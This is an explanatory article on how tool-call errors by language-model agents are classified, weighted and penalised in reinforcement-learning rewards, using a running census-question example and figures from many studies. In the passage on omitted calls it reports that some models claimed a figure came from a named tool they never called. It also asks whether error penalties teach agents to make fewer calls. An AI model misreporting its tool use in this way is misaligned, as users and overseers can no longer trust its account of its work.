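# Tool-use errors in language-model agents: how they are classified and weighted, and what penalising them in training does

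## How a tool-using agent works and where its calls can fail

A language-model agent is a language model that can act as well as write. Software around the model gives it tools, such as a search engine, a page reader or a Python interpreter, and carries out the requests the model writes for them. A request can fail because the software cannot read it, the tool does not exist or the code crashes. It can also fail for reasons outside the model's control, as when a web page does not load. Developers count these tool-use errors to find out what is wrong with an agent, and some also use the count in training to lower the score of attempts that contain errors. Researchers disagree about whether that helps, and their disagreement concerns both the loop in which an agent calls its tools and the arithmetic by which training turns a score into a change in the model.

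### The loop

The harness is the software around the model. Before work starts, it puts a description of each tool into the text the model reads. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to tools. *Tools* (2026), part of its specification, defines each tool by a unique name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which lists in machine-readable form the arguments the tool takes and which of them are required.

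The model then writes some reasoning and a structured call, usually a short piece of JSON (a text format for labelled data) with the tool's name and its arguments. The harness parses the call, checks the name and the arguments, runs the tool and appends whatever came back, result or error message, to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes its next step. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, a method for training models to solve mathematics problems with code, write the record after *k* rounds as

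$$s_k = r_1, c_1, o_1, \ldots, r_k, c_k, o_k$$

where *r* is a stretch of reasoning, *c* the code the model wrote and *o* the output of running it. The model produces each new *r* and *c* from the question plus everything already in the record. The interpreter produces *o* from the code. The full record of one attempt at a task is its trajectory.

The loop normally ends when the model writes a reply that contains no call, which the harness treats as the final answer. Anthropic's guide *How the agent loop works* describes an agent fixing failed software tests in four turns. It runs the tests, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, then reports in plain text that they pass. Developers can also end the loop early by capping turns or spending. ToRL's default setting allowed one call per problem, after which the harness ignored any further code and the model had to continue in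 prose.

The model receives only text from a tool, so if a call fails and the harness adds no message about the failure, the model has no sign that anything needs correcting.

### One question, three failed calls

Suppose a user asks by what percentage a town's population grew between its 2001 and 2021 censuses. The agent has a search tool, a page reader and Python. (The search tool and the page reader alone make up the minimal kit of a "deep search" agent as Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, define it; the agent keeps deciding what to search for, which source to open and when to stop.)

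The model's first search call lacks a closing brace, so the harness cannot parse it and returns an error message. The model corrects the call and gets back a list of titles, addresses and snippets. It requests the top result through the page reader, but the site returns "403 Forbidden", the standard code for a refusal. The next result opens and gives populations of 18,400 and 23,000. The model writes a short script to calculate the growth but leaves the commas in the figures, and Python raises an exception because it cannot read "18,400" as a whole number. The model removes the commas, reruns the script, gets 25 and correctly answers "25 percent".

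That is six attempted calls, of which three failed, and a correct answer at the end.

### Where each failure arises

The missing brace is a format error, meaning output that the harness cannot parse into a tool call or a final answer. Format errors occur at the earliest point in the loop, before the harness has identified which tool to run. In *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a report on training a mathematics model that uses Python, the harness looks for a marked block at the end of each turn and tries to parse the JSON inside it. If parsing fails, the harness returns the parser's error message to the model. This works only if the harness can detect that the model was trying to make a call. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that one model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote call syntax into its ordinary message text in an average of 1.8 turns per trial, and none of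 those calls ran. A harness that treats any reply without a call as final will accept such a message as the answer.

If the call parses, the harness compares it with its list of tools. A tool-call error is a call that names a nonexistent tool or has missing or invalid arguments. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that calls a tool named "browse" when it has no such tool. The running example has no error of this type, but a request to the page reader without an address would be one.

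Harnesses have differed on whether to show the model these errors. Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol were ambiguous about invalid arguments, and some harnesses caught them without telling the model. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a change proposal that the protocol has since adopted, gives the example of a flight-booking tool. The schema can require a date in the form dd/mm/yyyy but not a date in the future, so a past date passes the schema and the tool rejects it. A model that never sees the reason sends another past date; Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, typically repeated the same request three times. If the model receives the message "Dates must be in the future" and the current date, it can correct the year.

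Under the protocol, harnesses should now pass such rejections on to the model. Unknown tools and malformed requests remain in a separate class, "protocol errors", which harnesses may pass on, on the grounds that models are less likely to be able to fix them. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page for developers, goes further and describes a protocol error as a response that never reaches the model. The same mistake can therefore produce useful feedback for the model under one harness but not another, and the number of errors in a trajectory depends partly on the harness.

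An execution error is a valid call that fails when run, like the script with the commas. In rStar2-Agent, code that reaches the interpreter can succeed and print something, succeed and print nothing, raise an error, or run out of time. The model reads the outcome in every case. Li and colleagues also return error messages, hoping they will help the model write better code on its next try, but keep only the last line of each to save space. One of their trajectories resembles the census example. The model wrote a program to evaluate a polynomial, got a TypeError, fixed the way the program stored its results and reached the right answer.

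The blocked page is an environment failure, a failed call whose cause lies outside the agent. Yu and colleagues list refusals with code 403, CAPTCHA challenges (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors) and pages that no longer exist. Environment failures and execution errors both arise when the tool runs, and they can be hard to tell apart afterwards. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, developers mark a failed call with a single field, `is_error`, which the examples set to true both when the model leaves out the "location" argument and when a weather service is down. The Model Context Protocol's *handling errors* likewise puts a misspelled book title and a timeout at another company's server under the same heading.

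The text of an error message often shows whether the model or the service caused the failure, but not always. Among the error codes for Anthropic's web search, "query_too_long" points to the model and "unavailable" points to the service, but "too_many_requests" could point to either, because the agent may have searched too often or other agents may have been sharing its quota. A dead link is also ambiguous, since the search engine's index may have been out of date or the model may have made up the address.

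### Failures without a message

All the failures so far can leave an error message in the trajectory. Others leave none. A tool can return a wrong value in the right format, and agents are much worse at noticing that than at noticing an explicit error. Kraishan injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks and ran six models on them. Faced with an explicit error message, the agents noticed that something was wrong 91.3% of the time. Faced with a believable but false value, they noticed only 58.8% of the time. (They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had in fact succeeded, so the second figure is less impressive than it looks.)

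The other silent failure is the omitted call, a tool call that the task required but the agent did not make. If an agent half-remembered the town's population and answered the census question without calling a tool, its trajectory would contain no recorded error, whether or not the answer was right, because no call ran that could fail.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures how often this happens on 750 tasks that require a tool. In each task, the tool returns a value that contradicts what a model is likely to remember, so answering from memory gives the wrong answer. The 19 models in the main comparison skipped the call on about 12% to 29% of these tasks. Two other models made no clean calls on any of them, but in several cases their answers attributed a plausible figure to a named tool as though they had called it. Soni suspects that the parser was partly responsible for the result of one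 of these two models. A badly formatted call that the harness doesn't recognise looks the same as an omitted call.

An agent may make only some of the calls a task needs. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) counts it as "under-calling" when a user asks for a film's director and lead actor and the agent looks up only the director. Yu and colleagues describe agents that stop searching before they have the evidence they need to answer the question.

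The log alone is also not enough to decide whether a call was needed, because a weaker model may need a calculator for a multiplication that a stronger model can do reliably without one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) defines necessity relative to each model's own ability. By that definition, models made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions, either by making needless calls or by omitting necessary ones.

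### How training scores an attempt

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called its reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the text of high-scoring attempts more probable and the text of low-scoring attempts less probable. The model learns only from its own attempts and their rewards, without being shown an example of a correct trajectory.

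The simplest scoring rule is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result is correct. Shang and colleagues extract the final answer, compare it with the correct answer, and give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, the census attempt scores 1, the same as an attempt with no mistakes.

Many of the experiments on tool use turn these rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, trace to an earlier paper called DeepSeekMath. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task with one another. (Li and colleagues used 16 per problem.) For each attempt *i* in a group of *G*, it computes an advantage:

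$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes the attempt's text more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The size of the advantage affects how much the probability changes.

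If four attempts at the census question earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The two correct attempts each get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the two incorrect ones get (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Some software divides by *G* − 1 instead of *G* when computing the standard deviation, which raises it to about 0.58 here and shrinks the advantages to about ±0.87.

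The advantages depend only on how rewards differ within the group. Li and colleagues gave wrong answers −1 instead of 0, but rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so they produce the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about that question from the group. (Implementations set a small minimum for the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero in this case.) When nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, the standard deviation is small and dividing by it enlarges the advantages, so a question's difficulty influences how much it counts. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, warns of this bias and gives a setting that turns the division off.

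According to Rane and colleagues, GRPO also gives every token the model generates in an attempt the same advantage (a token is a word or a piece of one). Suppose the two attempts that scored 1 are the census attempt, with its three failed calls, and one with no failed calls. Both get an advantage of +1, so the update reinforces the malformed search call and the script with the commas as much as the calls that worked.

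An error penalty subtracts from the reward when an error occurs, so it would put the messy attempt below the clean one. But in GRPO's standard form, the lower advantage would again apply to the whole attempt, including the second search, the page that opened and the corrected script. The website caused one of the three failures. And an agent that guesses without calling any tools makes no tool errors to penalise. Should the attempt with three failed calls score lower than the clean one? If it did, would the agent learn to write better calls or fewer calls?

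## Sorting failures into categories by rule

To score the census attempt by its errors, developers first have to find and label them. Training produces far more trajectories than people can read, so developers leave most of this work to a program. The simplest kind is a rule-based classifier, which runs an ordered list of yes-or-no checks on each step of a trajectory. It labels the step according to the first check that matches and skips the rest.

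### An ordered list of checks

For an agent like the one in the census example, the list could run as follows:

1. Can the harness parse the output into a tool call or a final answer? If not, the step is a format error.
2. Is the named tool on the harness's list? If not, the step is a tool-call error.
3. Do the arguments fit the tool's input schema? If not, the step is also a tool-call error.
4. Did a remote service time out or return an HTTP status code of 400 or above? If so, the step is an environment failure.
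5. Did the tool raise any other exception, or did the model's own code run out of time? If so, the step is an execution error.

A step that gets through all five counts as free of errors. The census attempt comes out like this:

| Call | What came back | First match | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, with a brace missing | Parser's error message | Check 1 | Format error |
| Search, corrected | List of results | None | No error |
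| Page reader, first result | 403 Forbidden | Check 4 | Environment failure |
| Page reader, second result | Page with both populations | None | No error |
| Script, with commas in the figures | Python exception | Check 5 | Execution error |
| Script, corrected | 25 | None | No error |

The program needs no language model, costs almost nothing to run and gives the same labels every time.

The order of the checks matters. Check 1 has to come first because checks 2 and 3 need a readable call. Many page readers raise an exception when a site refuses a request, so if check 5 came before check 4, it would classify the 403 as an execution error and count it against the model.

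The same principle can label a whole attempt instead of a single step, as Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *EgoBench*, a set of 1,590 tasks in which an agent watches a short first-person video and carries out a request, such as adding a particular wine to a shopping cart. They run five checks, $c_1$ to $c_5$, on each attempt $s$ and keep the first that matches:

$$\text{ErrorType}(s) = c_k, \quad k = \min\{\,j : c_j(s) \text{ is true}\,\}$$

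Five checks sort the agent's attempts into categories. The first looks for malformed output, which includes an attempt with no tool call. The second matches if the agent's queries missed an object that the video shows, and the third if any call used the wrong user ID. The fourth compares the agent's calls with a reference list written by human annotators and matches if any required call is missing. The fifth matches if the agent made every required call but the database still ended up in the wrong state, for example because the agent also changed something it shouldn't have. If none of the checks matches, the attempt is correct.

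Each attempt gets exactly one label, so a malformed call is not counted again as a missing one. The drawback is that the label depends on the order of the list rather than on when the mistake happened or how much harm it did. An agent that leaves out a required call early on and then gets the user ID wrong in its last call is labelled a hallucination. The rules also seem to conflict on corrected mistakes. Read literally, the formula would make the census attempt a format error because one of its calls did not parse, even though the agent fixed the call and answered correctly. Yet the same appendix defines an attempt as correct if it includes all the required calls and leaves the database in the right state.

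### Errors in deep search and deep research

Yu and colleagues designed their taxonomy for agents that search and read the web. System-level errors occur between the model and its tools, when the agent writes a call, searches or fetches a page. Task-level errors are mistakes in strategy or reading, which an agent can make even if every call works.

To count system-level errors, they ran MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model, on 403 questions from four test sets: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, the text-only questions from GAIA, and XBench-DS, which is also in Chinese. The attempts came to 19,574 steps, of which 7,242 (37%) contained an error. Added up over the four sets, the errors were:

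| Stage | Error type | What happens | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Tool call parsing failure | The harness cannot parse the call | 46 |
| Tool call | Incorrect tool name | The tool does not exist | 647 |
| Web search | Call formatting error | Required arguments are missing or invalid | 74 |
| Web search | Tool-function mismatch | The tool cannot do the job, as when the agent types a web address into a search engine | 2,597 |
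| Web search | Irrelevant query | The query drifts off the goal or contains the agent's own thoughts | 257 |
| Web search | Domain tool misalignment | The agent looks in the wrong source, as when it searches Wikipedia for a preprint's ID number | 2,030 |
| Web search | Syntactical query failure | Broken operators or stray characters guarantee no hits | 285 |
| Web fetch | Unsupported content modality | The page reader cannot handle the content, such as video | 87 |
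| Web fetch | Non-existent page | The link is dead | 42 |
| Web fetch | Anti-scraping blocker | The site refuses automated visitors | 1,127 |
| Any | New pattern | The error fits none of the types above | 50 |

Only part of this sorting works by rule. Regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, extract each call and the reasoning before it from the log. GPT-5 then reads the reasoning, the call and the tool descriptions, and picks a category. The table is based on nearly twenty thousand of these judgements.

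The five checks could have found some of these errors without a judge. Checks 1 to 3 would catch the parsing failures, wrong tool names and badly formatted calls, which make up 11% of the total. Another 17% are fetch errors, which usually leave a status code or a recognisable refusal. The remaining 72% are mostly calls that a harness would accept and run but that made little sense for the agent's goal. A few extra patterns would catch some of these. For instance, a search query that begins with "http" is almost certainly the address of a page the agent meant to open, and Yu and colleagues say such queries were common in their logs.

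On GAIA questions, 72% of steps contained an error, against 21% to 37% on the other three sets. The paper's text describes XBench-DS as the worst, but GAIA is far worse by the paper's own counts. Three quarters of the GAIA errors were tool-function mismatches or domain misalignments, the two categories that depend most on which tool the judge considers right. The paper also defines misalignment inconsistently, in one place as using an unsuitable specialised tool and in another as searching the general web when a specialised source was needed. It describes an agent with two tools, but the list given to the judge has seven, including a Wikipedia reader and a search of archived pages. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the GAIA figure comes from the agent's behaviour and how much from the judge's classification.

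Task-level errors need a judge from the start. Here GPT-5 reads the question, the correct answer and the transcript of the attempt. Yu and colleagues had it label attempts by MiroThinker and by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on the same 403 questions:

| Deep search error | What happens | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation neglect | The agent finds the evidence and does not use it | 50 | 6 |
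| Surface-level skimming | The agent relies on search snippets and does not open the sources | 34 | 38 |
| Premature stopping | The agent answers before it has all the evidence | 18 | 174 |
| Rabbit hole trap | The agent spends many steps on irrelevant pages or goes round in a loop | 26 | 5 |
| Ineffective query | The agent's queries are vague, badly aimed or repetitive | 79 | 67 |
| No error | | 198 | 113 |

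The two models fail in very different ways, and the difference in premature stopping is too large to put down to noise in the labels. The finer categories are less trustworthy because the judge's printed instructions list "information missing" but do not mention observation neglect or surface-level skimming, so it is unclear what definition the judge used for those two rows.

Deep research agents, which write long reports instead of short answers, have three error types of their own. An agent may overlook contradictions between sources or rely too heavily on one of them. It may fill gaps with claims that its sources do not support, which Yu and colleagues call synthesis hallucination. It may also stray from the user's request. On 100 report-writing tasks, an agent called Open Deep Research strayed in 51 reports and made unsupported claims in 25. Step Deep Research strayed in 7 and made unsupported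 claims in 80, a difference that checking the format of tool calls would not reveal.

### One event, several labels

Other researchers draw the lines in other places, often because they want the labels for a different purpose.

*A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by stage to help companies repair their tools. (A REST API is a common kind of web interface that lets one program send requests to another.) Invocation errors are choosing the wrong tool or calling one repeatedly. Input errors are missing or invented parameters, wrong types and wrong values. Execution errors are denied access and server faults. Output errors are results that the agent cannot interpret or that are too long for it to read. Each category comes with a suggested repair, such as rewriting a parameter's description.

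The tests begin as direct requests to a business API with known arguments, and a language model rewrites each request as an instruction in ordinary English. Comparing the tested model's call with the original request can reveal a wrong value as well as a wrong type. Over 629 such tests, Mistral-Large passed an argument of the wrong type in 20% and a wrong value in 18%. For Llama-3.1-405B, the figures were 45% and 44%.

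In *When Agents Fail to Act*, Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026) study agents that match invoices against a database. They combine four error types with three tools (text recognition, database queries and database updates) to get twelve categories of failure. The error types are "not initialized", for a tool the agent never properly invoked; "arguments mismatch"; "error", for a call that fails when run; and "result mismatch", for output that causes problems later.

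*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) has the agent write its plan as a graph of subtasks, some of which can run at the same time. Four of its fourteen failure categories concern the plan: a wrong dependency between subtasks, a missing dependency, running subtasks in parallel when they must run in order, and running them in order when they could run in parallel. Four concern parameters: a wrong name, an invalid value, a missing parameter and a wrong type. The other six are an empty result, a timeout, a nonexistent tool, an unsuitable tool, a missing call and a redundant call.

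The table shows where five ordinary events would land in each scheme.

| Event | Yu and colleagues | Bandlamudi and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Liu, Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The call names a nonexistent tool | Incorrect tool name | No exact category | Not initialized | Invalid tool name | Format error |
| The call lacks a required argument | Call formatting error | Missing parameter | Not initialized or arguments mismatch | Missing parameter | Format error |
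| The agent omits a needed call | Premature stopping, at task level | No category | Not initialized | Missing call | Format error if it made no calls, otherwise usually a logic error |
| A remote tool times out | No category | Tool server error | Error | Timeout | No category |
| A website answers 403 | Anti-scraping blocker | Tool access error | Error | No category | No category |

Huang and colleagues define the broadest label, "not initialized", by malformed calls, wrong tool names and invalid parameter structures. It dominated the failures of their smaller models. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 failed this way on the update tool in 881 of 990 tasks with images. But when they read 200 sampled failures by hand, only about 32% were malformed calls. In the other 68%, the agent had not tried to call the tool. One model, told to query the database, instead wrote a sentence containing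 a payment amount and an invoice number and continued. A clearer error message could help only with the malformed calls.

A label can also attribute a failure to the wrong source. Bandlamudi and colleagues define "malformed output" as tool output that the agent cannot interpret. Their example is the message "Could not parse LLM output", followed by what looks like a finished answer. That message means the harness could not read the model's text, which is a format error.

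The studies also differ in what they count. Yu and colleagues count steps, including steps in attempts that went on to succeed. Bandlamudi and colleagues count the share of tests in which an error appears at least once, and one test can carry several labels. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,000 tasks on live servers, gives each failed task one primary label and leaves out successful tasks. A 10% rate therefore means something different in each study, even if the categories have similar names.

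### Deciding whose failure it was

Check 4 assigns blame by HTTP status code, which is a weak guide. Codes in the 400s mark errors by the client, which is whatever sent the request, and codes in the 500s mark errors by the server. Bandlamudi and colleagues follow this division and class the 400s as access errors. But the client includes the model, the harness and the developer's login details. A 400 ("bad request") usually points to a problem with the arguments the model wrote. A 401 normally means that the credentials, which developers supply, were missing or invalid. The website caused the 403 in the census example.

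Timeouts divide in the same way. The model could not have prevented a delay at an overloaded search service, but it did cause the timeout if a script it wrote loops forever. Check 4 therefore covers only timeouts from remote services, and check 5 covers those from the model's own code.

Counting blocked pages as agent errors can make an agent's score depend on which questions it gets. The same MiroThinker model ran into anti-scraping blockers on 7% of its steps in BrowseComp-zh and 0.7% in GAIA because the questions led it to different websites. A rule could classify the first block as an environment failure and an identical request made right after it as an agent error, since the model has by then read the refusal.

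Even errors that look like the model's own can come from a tool's documentation. In a test with 134 cases from a helpdesk system, Bandlamudi and colleagues added one worked example to each tool's description and changed nothing else about the tools or the model. The share of cases with a wrongly typed argument fell from 50% to 10%, and the share with no errors rose from 11% to 76%. A classifier would correctly have labelled those wrong types as the model's input errors, even though better documentation removed most of them.

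Researchers differ in how they treat failures the agent did not cause. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026), a test of software agents that work from images, removes infrastructure and access failures before labelling begins. In *TOBench*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) sorted failures by hand and kept a separate "Non-Agent Error" category, which they leave out of their chart comparing models. They had also dropped tasks whose tools were too unreliable. Guan and colleagues list timeouts and empty results alongside the agent's mistakes. This suits their test of whether an agent can recover from a failure, whoever caused it, but the same list would be a poor basis for a penalty.

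Bandi and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by labelling the agent's response to a fault instead of the fault itself. Their servers are real and return real rate limits and temporary faults. If the agent handles one of these badly, the failure is classed as "failed error recovery", a category that accounted for 10.3% of the failures they diagnosed. A person or a model must therefore decide what a reasonable response would have been.

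### False alarms

A simpler classifier than the one above would just search each result for the word "error". On the census question, it could count a successful call as a failure, because a page of population estimates may well mention a "margin of error". Documentation, forum posts and server logs are also full of the word, and agents often read them because they are trying to fix something. Yu and colleagues find blocked pages partly by matching keywords such as "CAPTCHA", which could misclassify an article about CAPTCHAs as a blocked page.

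Structured fields, such as a status code, an exception type or an error flag set by the tool, are safer than free text because they cannot be confused with the contents of a page. They still have to be read in context. Test programs normally return an error exit code when tests fail, so a strict classifier would have recorded a failed call when the coding agent in Anthropic's guide first ran its tests, although the call did exactly what the agent needed. Conversely, some websites send their "access denied" page with the code 200, which means success, so check 4 would miss the failure.

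### One mistake, several errors

The classifier treats every step alike, so it can count one mistake many times. The Cursor editor, for example, sent the same invalid date three times, which could be one error or three. A simple rule for repeats is to skip any step whose tool, arguments and error message all match an earlier failure. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with medical records, similarly counts distinct error episodes and ignores repetitions of an earlier error.

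Matching calls will not help if the first mistake leads to different ones. Guan and colleagues describe an agent planning a vegetable garden that made a call with an argument of the wrong type, and the tool returned an empty result. The agent blamed an earlier subtask and restarted the whole workflow, which led to further errors. It took 18 rounds to do what should have taken 6. The original call fits two of their categories, wrong type and empty result, and the restarted calls fit a third, redundancy. Counting the labels would make the agent appear to have many weaknesses, when the trouble began with one argument of the wrong type and one wrong diagnosis.

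Several groups try to label only the root error, not its consequences. Annotators for *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, mark the earliest error that contributed to the failure and that the agent never corrected. AgentRx, described in *AgentAtlas* (2026), looks for the first step from which the attempt could not recover. The guidelines for *HINTBench* (2026) tell annotators to label the direct cause of each risky step and to mark separate failures separately. All of these require a judgment about what would have happened otherwise, which a log does not contain. The missing brace in the census example was the earliest error, but it had no later effect because the agent fixed it on the next turn.

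### Calls that work and achieve nothing

A query can satisfy the schema, run without an exception and pass all five checks, yet return ten results unrelated to the question. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), a study of how agents fill in parameters, describes a milder form, in which a badly chosen parameter narrows the results without making the call fail. The agent then works from an incomplete list without knowing it.

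Unlike a missing parameter, a redundant call doesn't produce an error message. Guan and colleagues scored how well models diagnosed each type of error in a trajectory, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both models they examined closely scored lowest on redundant calls. GPT-4o-mini scored 32 on them, compared with 58 on missing parameters, and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 69, compared with 82.

Rules can detect some of these failures if the developer knows in advance which calls the task requires. Liu, Niu and colleagues detect missing steps this way, with a simple count. But people must write the reference lists of required calls, and their annotators finished only 2.2 tasks an hour. A reference list can also be unfair, because there is often more than one way to find a fact. Bandi and colleagues therefore recorded a reference solution for every task but did not use it to decide whether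 an agent passed. Instead, they check the final answer against a list of facts it should contain.

The alternative is to use a language model as a judge, which can compare a query with the reasoning before it and detect when the two don't match. But judges also make mistakes. Guan and colleagues compared theirs with human annotators on 400 examples for each of 13 criteria. With three possible scores (0, 0.5 or 1), the judge gave the same score as the humans 81% of the time. That may be accurate enough to compare two agents over thousands of steps, but it is a weaker basis for penalising a single call.

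Rules miss many failures. Bandi and colleagues had a program diagnose about 6,900 failed tasks from 20 models. Malformed parameters, which a schema check catches, were the main cause of 6.9%. Another 63.3% had nothing to do with making calls. In these, the agent misunderstood the task, drew the wrong conclusion from good results, or stopped too early. Stopping early was the main cause of 42.8% of the failures of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 41.4% of those of GPT-5.4, both among the stronger models in the comparison. OpenAI's o3 Pro made no tool call in 40.1% of its failed attempts, although the tasks required one.

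## How severity weights are set and what they do in training

In a plain count of errors, a missing brace counts as much as a crashed script. To turn error labels into a score, developers give each category a severity weight, a number that sets how much an error of that kind counts. Translation reviewers have long used such weights. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a common framework for marking translations, a minor error usually carries a penalty of 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. A critical error therefore affects the score as much as 25 minor ones, though that ratio is open to dispute. Agent developers have no such shared scale, and in training with GRPO, the effect of a weight can differ greatly from the value they set.

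### Where the numbers come from

The simplest way to set weights is by hand. In *ToolSciVer*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) train models to decide whether the tables, charts and figures in a scientific paper support or refute a claim. The models can call tools that read one row or column of a table, turn a chart into text, or enlarge part of a figure. The penalty is 0.20 for the first malformed call and 0.30 for the first call that fails when run. The researchers say they use graded penalties instead of a single flat one to give the model more detailed feedback, but they don't explain why a failed run should be penalised one and a half times as much as a malformed call, or justify any of the other values.

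Another approach is to ask people how much each error mattered. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with software and debugging experience read 148 agent trajectories and rated the impact of each of 841 errors as low, medium or high. In one example, the annotator gave a low rating to the agent's code for printing a directory listing one letter per line, but a high rating to the agent's claim, made without looking further, that the listing held no file paths. Badly formatted output and ignored instructions made up 42% of all errors, and about 44% of that group had low impact. An unweighted count would therefore include many errors that hardly mattered.

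These ratings would need considerable work before they could serve as weights. The three levels have no numbers attached, so a developer would have to decide whether one high-impact error should count as much as two low-impact ones or twenty. The annotation rubric doesn't define the levels either. Reviewers who checked part of the data changed between 5% and 6% of the steps, so they mostly accepted what the first annotator had written, but two people rating the same errors independently might agree less often. The work also took about two hours per trajectory, including checks, and a training run can produce more than ten thousand trajectories.

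A language model can do the rating instead. In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a judge model score each step of an attempt from 0 to 10. The prompt sets scores of 0 to 1 for a fatal error, 1 to 3 for a significant one, and 3 to 5 for a minor or recoverable one, without justifying these ranges. The rest of the prompt makes clear that the numbers are scores, but they are listed under an instruction to "penalize" errors, and a judge that read them as deductions would penalize minor errors most.

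Zhu and colleagues used the judge to choose among several attempts at answering a question, not to train the agent. On 165 GAIA questions with four attempts each, picking the attempt with the highest score gave 59.4% correct answers. Showing the judge all four and asking for the best gave 63.0%, a difference of six questions. The comparison prompt they print describes penalties only in words, with a major penalty for fatal errors, a moderate one for significant errors and a minor one for minor errors. The result doesn't prove that using numbers did harm, since the judge could also see the attempts side by side, but it suggests that a judge's ranking is more useful than its absolute scores.

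*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents on multi-turn tool tasks, does explain its weights. An error has a higher weight if the log shows clearly what went wrong and how to repair it. A call that the task didn't need starts at 2.0. A tool response that differs from the expected one starts at 0.9, because the mismatch could have many causes. The weights then change during training. The reasoning is plausible, but the paper reports no comparison with other starting values.

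The harm an error does and how clearly the agent can learn from it can justify opposite weights. Deshpande and colleagues warn that failures of an outside service, though rare, can be catastrophic because agents often can't recover from them. If developers turned impact ratings directly into penalties, the agent would be penalised most for events it may not have caused. A missing brace, by contrast, does almost no harm if the agent corrects it on the next turn, yet it is entirely the model's doing and easy to fix. Harm is the natural measure for deciding which part of a product to repair first, but it seems a poor one for training when used alone, since a penalty can only change what the model does.

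### A penalty in full

The reward that Zhou and colleagues use for an attempt is

$$R = s\,(r_{\text{ans}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{fmt}}) + 0.1\,r_{\text{len}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{tool}}$$

Here *r*<sub>ans</sub> is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *r*<sub>fmt</sub> gives up to 1 for laying out the final reply correctly. The length term *r*<sub>len</sub> is zero for most replies and falls towards −1 as a reply approaches the maximum length. The factor *s* depends on how many tool calls the agent made. The error penalty is *r*<sub>tool</sub>, which adds up these charges:

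| Event | First time | Each further time |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed turn | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Execution failure | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| No valid final answer after at least one tool error | −0.40 | |

The total cannot go below −1.5. A turn is "malformed" if it contains a format error or a tool-call error, so a call that the harness can't parse receives the same penalty as one that names a nonexistent tool. A turn with two calls is also malformed.

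Suppose an attempt has two malformed turns and one execution failure, then ends without a valid answer. The penalties add up to 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1.00. The formula multiplies this total by 0.1, so the attempt's reward falls by 0.10. The largest penalty, 0.40 for ending without a valid answer, applies to attempts that have usually already missed the full point given for a correct answer.

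The cap has little effect because the agent can make at most five tool calls. If malformed turns count towards that limit, the worst case is one malformed turn, four execution failures and a bad ending, which adds up to 1.35. The multiplier of 0.1 keeps the penalty small relative to the reward for a correct answer.

With these penalties, the census attempt from the first section would lose 0.05 for its malformed call and crashed script, or 0.065 if the harness also counted the refused page as an execution failure. Zhou and colleagues don't classify environment failures separately, so their larger penalty applies to the category where the model is less certain to be at fault.

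The factor *s*, which they call the tool-efficiency coefficient, can take away much more than the error penalty does. Let *m* be the number of calls in the attempt and *n* the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt at the same question. Then

$$s = \cos\frac{m\pi}{2m+5} \ \text{ if } n = 0, \qquad s = \sin\frac{m\pi}{m+n} \ \text{ if } n > 0$$

If no attempt in the group is correct, *s* is 1. If some attempt got the answer without any tool, one call reduces *s* to 0.90, and the reward for a correct, well-formatted attempt falls from 1.10 to 0.99. A successful but unnecessary call therefore lowers the reward by 0.11, compared with 0.03 for a first execution failure.

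Retries are also penalised heavily. Suppose the best attempt needed one call, and another attempt made a call that failed, corrected it and reached the right answer. If failed calls count in *m*, the second attempt has *m* = 2 and *s* = 0.87. It loses about 0.15 through the coefficient and 0.03 through the error penalty, so most of the loss from the error comes through the coefficient, which doesn't measure errors directly.

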